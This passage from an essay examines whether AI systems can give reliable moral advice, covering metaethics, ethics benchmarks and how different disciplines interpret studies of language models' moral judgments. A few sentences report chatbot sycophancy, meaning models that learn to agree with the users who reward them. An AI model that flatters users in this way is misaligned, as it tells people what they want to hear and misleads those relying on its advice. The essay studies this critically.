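The designs debated in 2016 would probably differ in how much they flattered their users. Users of Savulescu and Maslen's adviser would set the weights of their values before any quarrel began, so a woman who had given fairness a high weight couldn't quietly lower it when her sister complained. If she had set the weights honestly, the adviser would sometimes give her advice she didn't want to hear.

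A machine with written principles wouldn't favor whoever was asking, but it would depend on that person for the facts. One sister might say she had borrowed a coat, and the other that it had disappeared from her wardrobe. The machine could apply its rules correctly to each story and clear both sisters, so it would also have to ask about the other side.

The advice of a machine that learns depends heavily on whose judgments it learns from. The workers who supplied Delphi's examples were judging strangers and had no reason to spare anyone's feelings. A chatbot that learns from the preferences of the people it advises is learning from people with a stake in the advice. The defenders of learning in 2016 worried about prejudice and ignorance in the examples but paid less attention to the possibility that users would reward a machine for agreeing with them.

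Hybrid designs could use written principles to correct for sycophancy, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do. These principles may have reduced it, but Klem and Peters still found plenty of it in both companies' apps.

Philosophers who oppose moral deference would expect people to adopt a machine's verdicts without understanding them. Krügel's results fit that prediction imperfectly, because ChatGPT gave arguments that some participants may have found convincing. That isn't very reassuring, since participants who read the opposite arguments were convinced too, and reasons protect a user only if she also hears those on the other side. Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask chatbots for alternative arguments. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers present competing values together, so that users don't simply follow whichever they heard last.

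## Why the disciplines still disagree

Researchers now know a good deal about the verdicts chatbots give and how people react to them. They still disagree about whether a machine can give reliable moral advice, partly because they disagree about what moral judgments are. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, presented at the Stanford symposium, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argued that people can't know what to expect from a machine that makes moral judgments until they have taken a position on several old questions in metaethics.

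### A microscope or a weather model

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are correct, an AI adviser might show people moral facts they have missed, much as a microscope shows a doctor bacteria she couldn't otherwise see. For example, people tend to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A machine without this bias might estimate more accurately how much people ought to do about a famine.

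Antirealists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. They think people project their feelings and attitudes onto a morally neutral world, so a microscope would find nothing. Frank and Klincewicz think an antirealist can only expect a machine to do what people do when they make moral judgments. They compare such a machine to a weather model, which predicts what will follow from current conditions. The machine would take in a description of Flora's lunch and predict how people would judge it. Realists could build this machine too, since people make moral judgments whether or not there are moral facts.

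Frank and Klincewicz admit that this division leaves out some important views. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes one, held by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. She argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's basic moral principle, so some actions are wrong from everyone's point of view, even though she doesn't think moral truths exist independently of people. If she is right, an adviser could show that nearly everyone is mistaken by reasoning from their own commitments, without having to detect independent moral truths.

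### Beliefs, feelings and motives

Builders who want a machine to make its own moral judgments also have to choose between two views of what a moral judgment is. Cognitivists think it is a belief, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think it is more like a desire or an emotion, so that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is expressing disapproval of stealing. Cognitivism easily explains why people think they can be mistaken about morality. It also explains how they can reason from "if stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong", a sentence that doesn't express disapproval of anything. Non-cognitivism easily explains why two people can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about what is right.

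The other choice is between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. Internalists think that anyone who judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it, though other motives may be stronger. Externalists think a person can make the judgment and not care. Externalists say this is true of psychopaths, who can tell right from wrong but have no desire to act accordingly, while internalists say that psychopaths use moral words without making moral judgments.

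Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the easiest machine to build would combine antirealism, cognitivism and externalism. It would only have to produce sentences about what people ought to do, without detecting moral facts, feeling anything or wanting anything. They find this somewhat surprising because few philosophers hold all three views. The closest match is probably fictionalism, which holds that moral claims, including the machine's advice, are never strictly true but that people should go on making them because they are useful.

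They don't suggest that a theory is more likely to be true because it is easy to program. Their ranking also depended partly on the technology of the time. They favored cognitivism because programming languages such as Prolog handle sentences much better than feelings. A language model can write "that's awful" as easily as "that's wrong", although writing the words doesn't require the feeling.

Motivation matters less for an adviser than for a robot. A robot that judged it ought to rescue Max from the canal, but had no tendency to do it, would be useless. An adviser that wants nothing can still be useful, as long as you are motivated to rescue him yourself. Moral realism matters more, because it affects whether an adviser could be right when nearly everyone disagrees with it.

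### Correction or error?

Suppose a machine has given sensible answers to every familiar moral question, but then its answer in Flora's country is that eating chicken is seriously wrong, when nearly everyone there thinks it is fine. The answer may correct a moral error, or it may result from a fault in the machine. Frank and Klincewicz point out that people can check the answer only by seeing how well it fits their other values, principles and judgments. Both a correction and a mistake will fit some of these badly, so a poor fit doesn't show which one the answer is.

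Doctors can check what a microscope shows by other means. If it shows a certain bacterium, they can prescribe a drug that kills it and see whether the patient recovers. The builders of a weather model can compare its forecast with the next day's weather. Builders can test an AI adviser that predicts people's moral judgments by surveying people, but they have no similar test for one meant to improve on those judgments.

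LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers, so it needs correct answers. Researchers who build one for ethics assume that there are moral facts and that they know them. In practice, they often use either dilemmas that philosophers designed to have no agreed answer or records of what people say they would choose, such as the Moral Machine data.

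An antirealist might reply that if there are no moral facts, what people find acceptable is the closest thing to a correct answer. LaCroix accepts this reply in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), but he objects that researchers often measure opinions and then describe the result as if they had measured ethics. He and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" rather than "ethics", because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

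That is good advice about labels, but it doesn't make tests of moral advice worthless. Even someone who rejects moral facts can mark an adviser down for recommending that people humiliate their friends for fun. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that no test can cover every situation a machine will meet. But an incomplete test can still identify some bad advisers, just as a driving test keeps some bad drivers off the road without covering every situation they might face.

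### Checking advice without an answer key

People can test an AI adviser on settled cases and trust it more on hard ones if it does well, as they often do when choosing human advisers. However, Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, observes that nearly everyone already knows there is something wrong with lying, causing injury and breaking promises. A moral expert must know significantly more. A utilitarian machine and a Kantian one could both pass a test of easy cases but give opposite advice about whether to leave Jones in the transmitter room.

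Cholbi argues that moral expertise includes knowing the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for instance, only utilitarians can be moral experts. People would then have to know which theory is correct before they could be sure of recognizing an expert, and anyone who knew that would need an expert less. Particularists such as Dancy would reject this argument because they don't think good moral judgment requires a theory.

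Some harder cases from history now have settled answers. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before the abolition of slavery and test whether its answers favor abolition. If they did, that would be some evidence that a machine can improve on the prevailing moral opinion of its time. It wouldn't be conclusive, since slavery always had some opponents and the model might be repeating their arguments.

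Reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments to fit each other, gives a surprising verdict a better chance of being accepted. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, prefers this method. He thinks builders of moral advisers can't simply copy human experts, because there is no agreed standard for deciding which experts are right. Suppose an adviser recommends that a health service stop paying for expensive treatment for elderly people, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone objects that everyone deserves equal respect at any age. The group might then limit the principle of doing the most good, or keep it and accept the recommendation. Richter adds that people need to examine their background assumptions, such as what they count as harm and which animals they think suffer as humans do.

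An adviser can win an argument in this process even if everyone disagreed with it at first. But careful people may end up with different views, and the adviser may influence the judgments that people use to check it. If Flora talks to a chatbot for a month and comes to agree with it, the chatbot may have been right or merely persuasive. A fairer check would have some people think the question through without the chatbot, and others discuss it with a chatbot that argues the opposite.

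The quality of the adviser's reasons is probably the best guide to whether a surprising verdict corrects a mistake. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence. Fifty-two compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of a crowd or experts. Only ten assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to assess reasonableness much more often, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They think a good adviser should avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes.

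If a machine has found something people have missed, it should be able to identify it. The danger of this standard is that evaluators might decide too early which verdicts are clearly unreasonable, and reject a correct but shocking one before considering the argument for it. They would do better to look at the reasons first. They should also check whether those reasons produced the verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues say none of the 69 papers checked this.

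Some tests don't require any view about which verdict is right. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran nine leading models as agents in three simulated jobs, with 10,500 trials for each model. In one job, the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The researchers counted either choice as defensible and checked four other things:

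- whether the model made the same choice when they reworded the case
- whether its choices moved in only one direction, if at all, as the leak got worse
- whether it chose consistently and not almost at random
- whether it took the better option once everyone involved preferred that option and the authorities allowed it

No model met these conditions in all three jobs. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, which is strong evidence of a fault, whatever one thinks about morality. But passing wouldn't show that a model had good values. An agent that always waited would pass the first three checks, and a consistently callous one could pass all four if it behaved well whenever everyone agreed. The tests were also about acting, and an adviser, unlike these agents, can tell the user that the decision is close.

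### Getting the reason right

Fisher and colleagues report that the participants at Dagstuhl left open whether a machine has to get right only how people ought to act, or also why. Rival theories can agree about how to act partly because people can often restate a theory about duties as one about consequences, for example by counting a broken promise as a bad consequence in itself. With enough adjustments like this, the two theories would recommend the same action in every case, and no test of a machine's verdicts could show which theory it used. The Dagstuhl group thought that going this far would stretch the word "consequence" until the result was no longer much use.

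Real machines are more likely to agree only in the cases that someone has tested. Suppose one adviser tells Flora to avoid the chicken because the bird suffered, and another tells her to avoid it because the farm polluted a river. At the next restaurant, the chicken comes from a farm that doesn't pollute but treats its birds cruelly. The advisers now disagree, which only someone who knew their reasons could have predicted. Asking for an adviser's reasons is therefore useful even to testers who care only about its verdicts.

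If two machines agreed in every possible case, their reasons would make no difference to what Flora ordered. Those reasons could still affect how well she understood her choice. Hills cares a great deal about that understanding, but someone who only wants to avoid doing wrong would care very little about it.

### One result, four readings

Engineers tend to ask whether a system meets its specification, and computer scientists who train models often ask how well it predicts people's judgments. Psychologists study how people make moral judgments and respond to advice, while philosophers ask whether the advice is justified. But these are only tendencies. The philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong has helped build machines that predict judgments, and the computer scientists Dennis and Fisher warn that meeting a specification isn't enough.

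The same result can mean different things to different disciplines. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about driverless cars. They compared the models with people on nine preferences, including those about the victims' number, age, fitness and social status. Larger models' preferences tended to be closer to people's, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research lab MINT.

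For a computer scientist who wants to predict judgments, this is progress, although GPT-4, now an old model, exaggerated people's preferences. A feature that changed people's choices by about 60 percentage points changed GPT-4's by more than 90.

An engineer would need to see the specification to judge whether the result was good. If the car must ignore social status, a model that shares people's preference for saving high-status victims has a fault, however many people have that preference.

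A psychologist might wonder what the human answers mean, since people don't always do what they say they would do in a dilemma on a screen. The psychologist might also want to know whether seeing the model's choice would change people's minds.

A philosopher would ask what justifies each preference. The reason to save more people is obvious, but a good reason to save an executive before a homeless person is hard to think of. So agreeing with people counts in the model's favor when the choice depends on the number of victims, but against it when the choice depends on their status.

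All four could be right, because they answer different questions. They conflict when someone uses the answer to one question to settle another. For example, some studies found that people preferred AI's moral reasoning to human reasoning, which is a finding about how people respond. In response to these studies, the philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of AI's "moral expertise" "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

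Such mistakes are easier to make when disciplines share vocabulary. In *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, Stich (2024) describes what happens when neighboring disciplines use one term for importantly different things, as philosophers and biologists long did with "altruism". Even "moral psychology" has two meanings, as Malle and Robbins explain in *Modern Moral Psychology*. Philosophers use it for a branch of moral philosophy often concerned with how people ought to think and act, while scientists use it for the study of how people actually make moral judgments, the subject of more than six thousand articles since 2010.

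The term "moral competence" now causes similar confusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models don't have it. If it requires only noticing what matters and judging well, they may have a good deal of it. This resembles the old dispute between internalists and externalists.

Psychological tests can also give conflicting results. MINT reports that GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students on a standard test of moral reasoning. But in another study, the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

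Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose separating two tasks that benchmarks often confuse. One is to predict how a population π would answer a moral question q, written as

P(j | q, π)

where j is a judgment. The other is to take the question and a moral theory T, and produce a judgment together with a valid argument for it from T's principles. A model could do either without the other. It might correctly predict that most people would rescue Jones immediately, yet be unable to give a valid argument for doing so. Or it might give a valid utilitarian argument for leaving him until the match ends, which most people would reject.

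The researchers looked at nine benchmarks and found that none had everything needed to test the second task properly. Their proposal would prevent a lot of confusion. But even a model that did both tasks perfectly might give bad advice, because neither task tests whether theory T is correct, and a valid argument from a false theory can have a false conclusion.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are empirical. For example, *MoReBench* disagrees with Zhu and Lazar about how well models reason. Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into noticing the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations and recommending an action. Their evidence is strongest for the first two abilities, and further experiments could test the others. Experiments could also show whether people who use AI advisers for years lose some of their own judgment.

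No experiment of this kind could show that the experts behind *MoReBench* were right about what matters. If they all gave animals too little weight, a model that matched their lists perfectly would make the same mistake.

Evidence is relevant to other disputes but unlikely to settle them. Frank and Klincewicz hoped that engineers might help philosophers, just as AI research already informs debates about consciousness. Language models offer internalists and externalists a new case, since they write fluent moral judgments although nobody has shown that they care about anything. But each side can describe the models as it describes psychopaths, with externalists saying that they make moral judgments and internalists saying that they only produce the words.

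Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) develops the idea that people's reactions to moral experts might also be evidence about whether there are moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should be better at discovering them, so moral realists have trouble explaining why it seems odd to defer to someone else's moral judgment. McGrath's puzzle is about people who know the same ordinary facts and are equally free of bias, so it doesn't arise when a machine just knows more about chicken farms. The puzzle would be weaker if people became comfortable deferring to a machine that was better than them at moral judgment itself. But to test whether they would, researchers would first have to show that the machine was better, and they have no agreed way to do that.

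The most ambitious recent plan for testing moral competence across disciplines is a roadmap that May, Google DeepMind researchers and others published in Nature in 2026. According to UAB Reporter, they want evaluators to use questions that models haven't seen before and to change one detail at a time. A competent model's judgment of someone who lies to their spouse should change if the lie hides a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday. The method combines controlled testing from engineering with the philosophical question of which reasons matter.

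This kind of test works best where people agree about what is morally relevant. Many people think it matters morally that the man drowning in the canal is your friend, while a strict utilitarian thinks it matters only if it affects the consequences. Evaluators would have to take a side before they could mark a model's answer. The roadmap accepts that no test can remove differences between cultures, and suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Those tests could show whether an adviser knows what people in a given place consider relevant, but realists would still want to know whether those people are right.
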